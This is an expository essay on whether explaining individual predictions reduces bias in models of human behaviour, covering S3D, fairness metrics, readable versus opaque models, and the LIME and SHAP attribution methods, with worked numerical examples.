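# Explaining individual predictions to reduce bias in models of human behaviour

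## What is claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Schools, banks, courts and websites keep records of what people have done and use them to predict what other people will do, such as drop out, repay a loan, reoffend or click a link. Software fits a statistical model to past cases with known outcomes, then applies it to new cases. Such a model can put a group of people at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Many of these models are also so complicated that the people who built them cannot say why a particular person got a particular score. Explaining individual predictions is meant to reduce bias by showing why the model gave a person that score, so that someone can spot a bad reason and act on it.

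In *Predicting and Explaining Behavioral Data with Structured Feature Space Decomposition*, Fennell, Zuo and Lerman (2018) present S3D, a prediction method related to the decision tree, and test it on records from sites such as Twitter, Khan Academy and Duolingo. In the abstract, they call explaining predictions "a critical step towards minimizing algorithmic bias". In the conclusion, they refer more mildly to algorithms "that can be examined for bias". Their experiments on 18 datasets measure how well S3D predicts, and none measures bias. That is no great fault in a paper about prediction, but it leaves the claim about bias as background that readers are expected to accept already. Whether they should accept it depends largely on what its terms mean.

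### The vocabulary

A *feature* is one recorded fact that a model takes as input. Fennell and colleagues had 14 features for each answer on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, including its length and its author's reputation, and predicted whether the asker would accept it as the best one. Acceptance is the *outcome* here, and the share of cases in which an outcome occurs is its *base rate*. In the Twitter data, the base rate of users passing on a link was about 7 in 10,000. A model typically produces a score, and a separate threshold turns the score into a decision.

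An *individual explanation* accounts for one prediction, such as why the model gave this student a score of 0.60, while an overall explanation describes how the model behaves across everyone. The two can differ because a feature that hardly matters on average may decide the prediction for a few people.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. The structure of a *readable model*, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms, is itself the explanation. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* would call only the very simplest models entirely interpretable. A long list of rules doesn't meet that standard, though a reader can still follow the one rule that applied to one person. For models that nobody can read, a separate method computes an *after-the-fact explanation*, usually by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. The result may be an *attribution*,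 which gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction, or a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the person's record that shows what would have altered the result. Molnar cautions that attribution methods are themselves a kind of model on top of the first one. The *fidelity* of an after-the-fact explanation is how closely it matches what the underlying model does.

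*Protected attributes* are traits on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, list age, sex, race, religion, nationality and disability among those that American or British law covers, and note that researchers add other traits relevant to their studies. For example, one group checked whether software trained mostly on urban students worked for rural ones. Deleting a protected attribute from the data does not remove the information about it that other features carry. Such features are called *proxies*. Several features that are each only slightly correlated with gender can together let a model of student dropout predict as if gender were among its inputs.

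Data are *sparse* when there are few observations of each person or when almost all of each person's features are empty. In the Duolingo data, which cover two weeks of language lessons, the median user had completed 7 lessons, while some had completed hundreds. Data are *heterogeneous* when they come from subgroups in which features relate to the outcome in different ways. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of admissions essays, whose features may predict success at college differently depending on an applicant's native language and home country.

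### A student refused a place

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A school uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of dropping out. The model starts every applicant at 0.20 and adds 0.40 for those who mostly study at night. The school rejects anyone at 0.50 or above, so it rejects the night students, who score 0.60, and admits the day students, who score 0.20.

The applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B. In group A 20% study at night, and in group B 80% do. The model's inputs don't include group membership, but the mean risk is 0.28 for A and 0.52 for B, and the school turns away 20% of A and 80% of B. Night study is a fairly strong proxy for group membership, because guessing "B" for every night student and "A" for every day student would be right 80% of the time.

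American law distinguishes two possible objections here, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means applying a rule that is not neutral about the protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group much more than others, and it requires no proof of intent. The school's rule would count as disparate impact, as do most unfair algorithms according to Kizilcec and Lee.

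Real systems of this kind exist, with longer formulas. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the Dropout Early Warning System that Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. The system gave educators a risk score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9, computed from more than 40 features. The consequence of a high score was less clear than in the invented school, because the department issued no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did with them.

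### Measuring unfairness

Whether the school's rule is unfair depends on which of several formal definitions is used. Here $D=1$ denotes a refusal, $Y=1$ a student who would drop out, and $G$ the student's group.

*Demographic parity* asks for equal rates of favourable decisions, and so of refusals:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

The school misses parity by 60 percentage points. But parity alone is a weak guarantee. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a decision-maker could satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the outcome.

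Their alternative compares error rates. *Equalized odds* requires the refusal rate to match across groups among students who would have dropped out, and again among those who would have finished:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

A looser version, *equal opportunity*, applies only to people with the good outcome, here the students who would have finished. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that the school's scores are accurate, so 60% of night students and 20% of day students would drop out in either group. Of 100 applicants from A, 72 would finish, and the school refuses 8 of those 72. Of 100 from B, 48 would finish, and the school refuses 32 of those 48.

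| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly study at night | 20% | 80% |
| Mean predicted risk | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Refused a place | 20% | 80% |
| Refused, among those who would have finished | 11% | 67% |
| Refused, among those who would have dropped out | 43% | 92% |

So the scores can be exactly right while the error rates are still very unequal. More generally, when base rates differ, demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration (scores that mean the same thing in every group) cannot all hold. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note this in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications.

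*Individual fairness* drops the groups and compares people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people get similar treatment. For a yes-or-no decision, with $p(x)$ the chance that person $x$ meets a refusal, the condition is

$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

where $d$ runs from 0 to 1 and says how different the two people are for the task at hand. The school refuses every night student and no day student, so its rule passes only if a day student and a night student are as different as two applicants can be. If $d$ measured academic preparation instead, two equally prepared students with different hours would be enough to show a violation. Somebody has to choose $d$, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying it among the most challenging parts of their framework.

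An auditor can compute all of the group measures without explaining any predictions. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on decisions, outcomes and group membership, not on the features or the model's form. The refusal rates above require only a list of applicants, their groups and the school's decisions. The error rates also require outcomes, which are harder to get because a school never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have finished.

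An explanation might show the source of a gap that the rates alone leave open. A school that looked at group membership directly could also end up refusing 20% of A and 80% of B. Hardt and colleagues prove that their own approach has a similar limit, since situations that call for different intuitions about fairness can produce identical statistics, and no oblivious test can tell them apart. Popoola and Sheppard describe a model that passes the usual outcome measures but still weighs evidence differently by group. In their hypothetical example, two loan applicants who are alike except for their group both get the loan, so approval rates would not show that the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

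### From an explanation to less bias

An explanation can change a decision only if someone acts on it. In the literature, that person is the developer, the decision-maker or the person affected by the decision.

**The developer repairs the model.** *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a strongly optimistic review, argues that developers must be able to identify bias before they can correct it. In one of its cases, researchers applied LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, to models that predict reoffending by convicted juveniles. They found that the models relied largely on static variables (fixed facts about a person) wherever these were available. At the school, the developer would read "plus 0.40 for night study" from the formula and ask whether night study ought to count. The developer might then drop the feature, shrink its weight or record something better,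 such as whether the applicant has a job.

This assumes that the explanation has high fidelity, that the problem lies in an identifiable feature, and that the developer can tell an objectionable feature from a harmless one. A developer who does not know how night study is distributed across A and B has no particular reason to object to it. The repaired model also has to be worth using, and without night study this one would give every applicant the same score.

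Researchers are still testing the detection step. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested whether hate speech detection models' predictions that rely heavily on sensitive words, according to explanations, are also unfair by a separate measure. The correlation was generally high for the best explanation methods. Surprisingly, fidelity did not determine which methods did well.

**The decision-maker overrides the prediction.** Kizilcec and Lee suggest that if a model gave reasons for predicting that an applicant will do badly at college, decision-makers could use those reasons to assess fairness, among other things. An admissions officer might see that night study accounts for all of an applicant's extra risk, and know that this applicant works days to pay the fees. The officer could then admit the applicant anyway, without changing the model.

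For this to reduce bias, the officer needs the authority and time to depart from the score, and must be able to recognise a bad reason from a single case, without the table above. The officer must also read the explanation correctly. "Night study raises the risk" describes a correlation in past records and does not imply that moving the same student to daytime hours would keep them enrolled. Finally, the officer must override predictions even-handedly. Kizilcec and Lee worry about an officer who distrusts the system and questions its predictions only when they go against a stereotype. Experiments are needed to find out how people behave in that position.

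**The person affected contests the decision.** Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, distinguish three things a person might want from an explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to change the result in future. The last two are easy to confuse because the same explanation can serve both. A refused applicant who is told "you would have had a place if you studied during the day" might change their hours and apply again. Researchers call this *recourse*, and it leaves the rule unchanged. The applicant might instead contest the decision by replying that the record is wrong, or that study hours are not a valid reason to refuse anyone.

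In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) reserve the word *contestability* for the second kind of response, and define it as providing enough information for someone to demand that a decision be revoked. Both kinds of response differ from *justification*, which concerns whether anyone should be using the model at all. The burden of proof for justification lies with developers and the authorities who use the model, whereas in a contest the applicant has to detect the error. Contesting a decision therefore assumes that the explanation reaches the applicant, that it contains enough to reveal a mistake to a layperson, and that somebody with the power to reverse the decision will listen. The law on that last point varies by country.

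A successful repair changes every later prediction, whereas an override or a successful complaint changes one decision. Either can lead to a repair only if someone collects the cases and passes them to the developer.

### What the literature claims

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, set out to find what researchers were actually asserting. Starting from 1,003 records as of September 2022, they filtered down to 122 articles published since 2016, followed citations in both directions and ended with 175. They then coded the individual claims and sorted them into seven types. According to these, explainable AI

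- helps achieve fairness, of no specified kind;
- enables people to report whether a model meets a formal criterion of fairness;
- enables people to analyse where unfairness comes from;
- enables people to mitigate it;
- informs people's own judgement of whether a model is fair;
- improves people's perception of its fairness;
- enables people to put their own, unformalised ideas of fairness into practice.

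The survey separates *epistemic* goals, which are about seeing unfairness, from *substantial* goals, which are about changing it. Reporting and analysing unfairness are epistemic goals, while mitigating it is a substantial goal and corresponds to the developer's repair. The distinction matters for the school, which could have a perfectly clear explanation of the night-study rule and still refuse 80% of group B every year. The claim about perceptions is separate from all three routes, because applicants may come to feel better about a decision procedure that has not changed.

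Of the articles in the survey, Deck and colleagues count 84 that evaluated methods on data, 76 that were conceptual and 29 that studied people, with some in more than one category. They list about forty works that support the claim about mitigation and only two that criticise it. For the claim that explanations inform human judgement, they list nearly fifty in support and about forty critical. The mitigation claim may have drawn less criticism just because fewer people have checked it, so it is not necessarily the safer claim.

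Deck and colleagues' main complaint is that the claims they survey are vague. In one work, understanding a system's inner workings is "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness", which makes explanation necessary for fairness. Deck and colleagues reply that classification rates can show a model to be formally fair without any explanation method. In another work, explainability is the capacity to "guarantee fairness", which makes it sufficient. They reply that a fully transparent model can still seem unfair to some of the people it affects. They also find that many claims include no reason why relying on a sensitive feature would be wrong, and that others overstate what the methods can do.

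They ask anyone making such a claim to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method is supposed to produce that fairness, and who benefits. Fennell and colleagues provide a method, S3D, but their sentence doesn't specify the other three.

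## Can a model of behaviour be simple enough to explain itself?

S3D, short for structured sum-of-squares decomposition, sorts past cases into blocks and gives each new person the average outcome of the block they fall into. The explanation of a prediction is a description of that block. Whether this helps anyone find bias depends on how S3D draws the blocks, especially which features it leaves out.

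### How S3D draws its blocks

Suppose eight users of a question-and-answer site have 1 to 8 earlier answers, respectively. The outcome is 1 if the asker accepted the user's latest answer as the best one and 0 if not. In order, the outcomes are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, so the mean is 0.5.

S3D starts from the *total sum of squares*, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their mean. Any division of the users into bins splits this total into two parts:

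$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2=\sum_p N_p(\bar y_p-\bar y)^2+\sum_p\sum_{i\in p}(y_i-\bar y_p)^2$$

Here $N_p$ is the number of users in bin $p$ and $\bar y_p$ is their mean outcome. The first sum on the right is the *explained* part, which grows as the bins' means move apart. The second is the *residual* part, the variation within the bins. Dividing the explained part by the total gives $R^2$, which runs from 0 to 1.

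Every outcome in the example lies 0.5 from the mean, so the total is 8 × 0.25 = 2. A cut after the third user leaves three users with a mean of 0 and five with a mean of 0.8. The explained part is 3 × 0.5² + 5 × 0.3² = 1.2, and $R^2$ is 0.6. S3D tries every possible cut and keeps the best:

| Cut after user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

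It then looks for the next best cut, and would go on until every bin was uniform if bins were free. To prevent this, S3D minimises a loss that charges a price $\lambda$ for each bin, where $|P|$ is the number of bins:

$$L = 1 - R^2 + \lambda |P|$$

S3D makes another cut only if it raises $R^2$ by more than $\lambda$. The best second cut here comes after user 6 and raises $R^2$ from 0.60 to 0.75. With $\lambda = 0.2$, S3D stops at two bins. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it makes the cut, then separates user 7 from user 8 and reaches an $R^2$ of 1. That model fits all eight users perfectly, but only by giving user 7 a bin of its own, and one user is a poor basis for predicting the next person with seven earlier answers. Fennell and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by checking predictions on data they hold back from the fitting.

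S3D bins every feature separately in this way and selects the one with the highest $R^2$. It then repeats the search among the remaining features, but now counts only what each would add to the division it already has:

$$\Delta R^2(P_j \mid P^S)=R^2(P^S\times P_j)-R^2(P^S)$$

$P^S$ is the existing division, $P_j$ is the binning of the candidate feature, and $\times$ means crossing them to form a grid. The penalty applies again, to the gain as a share of the variation still unexplained. A new cut runs through all the existing blocks it meets. An ordinary decision tree, by contrast, can put a different cut in every branch and return to the same feature further down. S3D uses each feature once, which makes the result much easier to draw. The search ends when no feature adds enough, and a second setting, $k$, limits how many features the model uses for prediction.

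The model's predictions are easy to read off. A ninth user with five earlier answers falls into the upper bin and gets 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the model predicts acceptance. The explanation is that askers accepted the answers of 80% of past users with more than three earlier answers.

That threshold fails for rare outcomes. On Digg, a site where users recommended news stories to their followers, the base rate was 0.0025, and on Twitter it was lower still. A model that always predicted "no" would be right 99.75% of the time on Digg and would be useless. Fennell and colleagues therefore use the largest threshold at which the model predicts at least as many positives as the training data contains. Four of the eight users are positives. The model predicts five positives at a threshold of 0.8 and none at any higher threshold, so the threshold would be 0.8. On Twitter it has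 to be far lower, so the model can predict "yes" for someone with only a small chance of passing on a link. In that case, showing readers the block average is less misleading.

### What the tests showed

Nine of the 18 datasets had yes-or-no outcomes and the other nine had numerical ones. Five datasets came from the online platforms Stack Exchange, Khan Academy, Duolingo, Digg and Twitter. The remaining 13 were standard benchmarks on subjects such as spam, house prices and breast cancer, some with fewer than 200 records.

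Fennell and colleagues compared S3D with four other models: lasso and elastic net, which are regressions that shrink the weights of unhelpful features; a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary; and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They split each dataset into five parts, fitted and tuned the models on four, and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set. In most cases S3D did about as well as the regressions and the support vector machine, with fewer features. The researchers describe its performance relative to the random forest as especially remarkable given how much simpler S3D is. A random forest given only the features S3D had selected often predicted numerical outcomes better than one given all the features.

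This is decent evidence that S3D predicts well for its size. It is weaker evidence that readability doesn't reduce accuracy, since a regression with few terms is also fairly readable. The comparison also left out boosted trees such as XGBoost, which build many trees in sequence and are a common choice when accuracy matters most.

On Stack Exchange, S3D selected five features: the number of earlier answers, how long ago the user signed up relative to others, and the answer's lines of code, words and links. An appendix to the preprint reads off an acceptance probability of 0.87 for users with more than 10,000 earlier answers. The blocks also reveal a pattern that a single weight for seniority would miss. Among most users, longer-standing members have their answers accepted more often, but above 3,587 earlier answers newer members do better. (In the extreme case, known as Simpson's paradox,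 a trend in the pooled data reverses within every subgroup.)

For Digg, the selected features were the user's activity, the number of stories they receive from people they follow, and the story's current popularity. The published paper adds a fourth, the user's in-degree, although it gives the number as three. Active users were more likely to recommend a story, and users who received more stories were less likely to.

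A single block is easier to read than the whole model. Five features with four bins each would make 1,024 blocks, and Fennell and colleagues show only four of the five Stack Exchange features, in a grid of small plots. Explaining the prediction for one person, however, takes at most five conditions.

The five features reach an $R^2$ of only 0.075 on Stack Exchange, so 92.5% of the variation in acceptance is between people in the same block. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that the standard deviation of the predictions is at most 14 percentage points. A user can see exactly why the model gave a score of, say, 0.6 but still learn little about why the asker turned the answer down.

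### How a protected attribute disappears

S3D drops features that the selected ones have made redundant. This is sensible for prediction but a problem for finding bias, because a protected attribute can be one of these redundant features.

Suppose that users 1 to 4 in the example belong to group B and users 5 to 8 to group A. Askers accepted one in four answers from B and three in four from A, so group membership alone has an $R^2$ of 0.25. S3D first selects the number of earlier answers, which has an $R^2$ of 0.60. Everyone in the lower bin is from B, so group membership can only help in the upper bin. Separating user 4 from the A members there would raise $R^2$ by 0.025, about 6% of the variation still unexplained. That is too little at $\lambda = 0.2$, so S3D leaves group membership out. The final model uses only the number of earlier answers, but it predicts 0 for three of the four members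 of B and 0.8 for everyone in A.

S3D does keep a record of what it dropped. For each unselected feature $j$ and selected feature $l$, it computes

$$a_{j,l}=\Delta R^2_j(\text{before selecting } l)-\Delta R^2_j(\text{after selecting } l)$$

and draws an arrow of that weight from $j$ to $l$. Fennell and colleagues call the result a *feature network*. In the example, an arrow of weight 0.25 runs from group membership to earlier answers, because the group's contribution fell from 0.25 to nothing. In the real Stack Exchange network, reputation points to earlier answers for the same reason. An analyst who found such an arrow leading from race or sex would know which feature to question.

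The arrow can exist only if someone recorded the attribute. The feature lists for the five platforms include no protected attribute, and Fennell and colleagues dropped the age and sex columns from one benchmark dataset. Their networks therefore could not have revealed a proxy for any of these traits, and the researchers report no other fairness test. An auditor who had the attribute could compute the arrows without letting S3D select it as a feature. Comparing the predictions by group would be an easier way to find a gap, so the network is useful mainly for identifying the features through which the gap arises.

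A missing arrow does not rule out bias either. The weight can be negative when a feature explains more after others have entered the model than it did alone, as happened with the number of words and links on Stack Exchange. For example, members of a group might do as well as everyone else overall, but have fewer earlier answers and do better than others with the same number. Group membership would explain nothing alone but something once earlier answers had entered the model, so it would get no positive arrow. A model built on earlier answers would still underrate the group.

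### The case for readable models

Fennell and colleagues conclude that simple algorithms can provide transparency in sensitive areas such as predicting recidivism "without sacrificing predictive accuracy", though none of their datasets concerns criminal justice. Rudin (2018) gives the full argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the usual reference. Rudin wants institutions to use readable models from the start instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards.

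Much of Rudin's case is about whether after-the-fact explanations are faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. So every such explanation is wrong somewhere, and a reader usually can't tell where. It can also match the predictions while giving the wrong reasons. COMPAS, for example, is a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model with race among its inputs to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. The same people would receive high scores either way, but a developer trying to repair the tool would need to know which account is true.

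Opaque scores are also hard to combine with other information. A judge who wants to adjust a score for the seriousness of the current crime has to know whether the score already includes it. COMPAS scores do not account for it, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Clerical errors are another problem, because COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

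Rudin's alternative is a machine-learned list of rules that predicts arrest within two years:

- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS produced it by minimising the share of misclassified people plus a penalty for each rule, much like S3D's penalty for each bin. CORELS finds the list with the lowest possible total, which took less than a minute for Broward County, whereas S3D takes the best step available at each point and may miss a better combination.

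Because the list is readable, anyone can see that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A defendant could object to that difference, and a legislature could forbid it. The list doesn't mention race, but Rudin says that age and criminal history were correlated with race in all the datasets she and her colleagues had used. Finding out how the rules affect different races therefore still requires a table of results by race, as it would with COMPAS.

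Readability helps most when a faulty rule looks wrong to someone who knows the subject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard example, a readable model of deaths from pneumonia in which asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern was real because doctors had treated asthmatic patients aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have endangered them. A doctor can spot that problem immediately, whereas a proxy such as night study or earlier answers is harder to catch because it often looks reasonable.

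Rudin expects accurate readable models to exist because many different models usually fit limited data about equally well. She calls this collection the *Rashomon set* and argues that if it is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a reason to look for one, and Rudin presents it as a conjecture about how often the search will succeed. She admits that the search can be hard because it takes expertise and heavy computation, and that companies have little to gain from selling a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would only require whoever introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable methods were.

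Some critics think Rudin asks too much of an explanation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) treats explanations of single predictions as tools in their own right, which researchers should refine and validate rather than abandon. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that it is broadly right to prioritise explanations people can follow over complete ones. I think the fidelity argument is weaker against some explanations than others.

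The explanation "You would have got the loan if you owed $1,000 less" involves no approximation, and a bank can check it by running the model again. Rudin instead objects that the smallest relevant change varies from person to person, and that such explanations don't help people weigh facts outside the database.

Whether a simple model explains itself also depends on the reader, since a short formula is little use to someone who can't interpret its terms. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), Bell and colleagues tested models in two areas of public policy and found that readable ones were not necessarily more explainable than opaque ones.

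### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and interpreting the results and fixing the data helped more than changing the algorithm. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by FICO, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. A readable model performed just as well and won a prize.

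Some recent comparisons strongly support Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which adds up readable curves for the features. This readable model scored 0.8430, while XGBoost, CatBoost, a neural network and TabICL (a large pretrained model for tables) scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. It processed 88,413 survey respondents in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

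The gap is larger in Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and a readable additive one had 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) They also built a predictor purely from after-the-fact attributions for the opaque model, which reached 0.895. This summary of the opaque model therefore predicted nearly as well as a readable model fitted from scratch.

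Performance depends heavily on which readable model is used. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets using macro F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight. On one dataset, the better of logistic regression and decision trees scored 0.701, against 0.716 for XGBoost. On another, the better of the two scored 0.448, against 0.638 for XGBoost. The paper's own method, a neural network that it classes as fully interpretable, scored 0.634 on that second dataset, though it is less readable than a set of three rules.

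Institutions also can't simply adopt one readable method as the best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best when the outcome was a number. For yes-or-no outcomes, which most decisions about people involve, no stable ranking emerged, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. The paper compared readable methods only with one another, so its results don't measure what is lost by giving up an opaque one.

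Simple models may lose little accuracy when predicting human behaviour. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used 15 years of survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers and their households were doing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the best scores among 160 submitted models, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect: 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off. The best entries only modestly beat a regression with four variables. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) extended the exercise to hundreds of outcomes and found that the winning methods offered little improvement over an extremely simple benchmark. S3D's score of 0.075 on Stack Exchange falls within the range of the challenge scores, although it was measured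 on the data used to fit the model and they were not. When records contain so little information about what people will do, a complicated model can improve little on a simple one.

Average error can still hide which cases a readable model handles worse. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) tested readable rules for decisions about 21,574 donated kidneys. The rules added essentially no error compared with XGBoost on kidneys that two models had certified, and most of the extra error came from those that only one had certified. If the hard cases in a school or a bank came mostly from one group, most of the extra errors would affect that group.

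### Simplicity can itself be unfair

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves a result that raises a concern about S3D. It considers an institution that admits the highest-scoring fraction of applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. True qualifications depend on an applicant's features, not their group, but fewer members of D have the features that lead to high qualifications. A *simple* model places applicants in cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average qualification as their score. S3D's blocks have essentially this form, as do short decision trees.

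A version of their college example shows what goes wrong. A college stops reading admissions essays to keep its formula simple. Among 100 applicants with the same grades, those with strong essays each have a true value of 0.9 and those with weak essays 0.4. Strong essays come from 30 of the 50 applicants in group A and 15 of the 50 in group D. The simple model gives all 100 applicants the same score, 0.625.

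Suppose the 15 strong writers from D, who score 0.9, get their own cell. The other 85 people average about 0.58. If the college admits 15 people, it now gets better students, and more of them from D, than if it chose at random from the original cell. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an improvement like this always exists if a simple model averages together people with different true values. The new model is at least as good on both counts at every admission rate, and strictly better at some.

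They also prove that simplifying a formula creates a reason to discriminate. Knowing an applicant's group adds nothing when the college can use the essays. Once the simpler formula drops them, the 50 applicants from A average 0.70 and the 50 from D average 0.55, so a college that cares only about accuracy gains by marking down applicants from D.

The theorem's improved model may be too complicated for anyone to read, and finding it requires the true values, which a real college doesn't have. An opaque model that never receives the essays has the same problem as a simple one. The theorem also counts a model as simple only if it lumps people into cells, so the proof doesn't apply to an additive model, such as the one that won a prize in the FICO contest, which can use every feature and still be readable. Such a model can still be biased, as Amsterdam learned from a readable model for screening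 welfare applications, but its designers don't have to discard the essay to make it readable.

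## Can crediting a prediction to its inputs reveal unfairness?

When nobody can understand a model by reading it, developers usually explain its predictions with attributions, which assign a number to each feature. A large number for race or sex would suggest that the model relies on that trait, but a zero does not show that the model is fair. The model used by the school that turned away night students ignores group membership, yet its mean predicted risk is 24 percentage points higher in group B than in group A.

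The two best-known attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. They can give different answers even for a model as simple as the school's.

### Fitting a simple model around one person

LIME needs no knowledge of how a model works, only the ability to run it. Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020), in *LimeOut*, describe the steps for a table of records:

1. LIME divides each numerical feature into ranges.
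2. It invents people by drawing a value or range for every feature at random.
3. It recodes each invented person as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 wherever they match the real person.
4. It runs the model on all of them and gives more weight to those who are closer to the real person.
5. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results. The coefficients of this formula are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

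$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-g(z')]^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the real person, $f$ is the model, $z$ is an invented person and $z'$ is that person's row of ones and zeros. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complicated formulas. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D(x,z)$ grows, at a rate that depends on $\sigma$. Bhargava and colleagues warn that $\sigma$ affects fidelity. If $\sigma$ is too large, everyone counts equally and there may be no linear formula that fits, while a value that is too small makes so few people count that even a constant would fit.

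Suppose the school adds group membership to its records and the model still doesn't use it. For a group B student who studies at night, switching to daytime study lowers the prediction by 0.40, and switching group leaves it unchanged. The formula 0.20 + 0.40 × (studies at night) fits every invented student exactly, so LIME credits night study with 0.40 and group with 0.

*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021) gives a more realistic example, a neural network that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. For one person labelled high risk, LIME attributed the label to having more than four prior offences, the length of a jail stay and being 45 or younger. The explanation might help the person check the record for mistakes but, like Rudin's list of rules, it doesn't show whether the network puts Black defendants at a disadvantage.

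### Averaging over every order

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing a student's features one at a time and noting how the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over every possible order:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

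$\phi_j$ is the attribution for feature $j$, $F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is a set of features revealed before $j$. Bars around a set denote the number of features in it, and $n!$ means $1\times2\times\dots\times n$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known.

The difficulty is in $v(S)$. The model needs a value for every input, so somebody has to decide how to fill in the features that are still hidden. The *independent* version draws them from the whole population, regardless of what is already known. The *conditional* version draws them from people who share the known features. For the night student from group B, they give these expected predictions:

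| Features revealed | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Group B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Night study | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the independent version, revealing night study adds 0.20 in either order and revealing group adds nothing. The attributions are therefore +0.20 for night study and 0 for group.

In the conditional version, the credit each input gets depends on the order in which the inputs are added. If group comes first, it raises the expected prediction from 0.40 to 0.52, because 80% of group B study at night. Night study then adds only 0.08. If night study comes first, it adds 0.20 and group adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives +0.14 for night study and +0.06 for group.

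Both versions account for the full difference between the prediction of 0.60 and the average of 0.40. The student, the model and the prediction are the same, so whether group "counted" depends on the convention used, and both conventions are sensible. The independent version shows which inputs the model uses, while the conditional version shows how each fact about a student changes their likely score. Being in group B does make a high score more likely.

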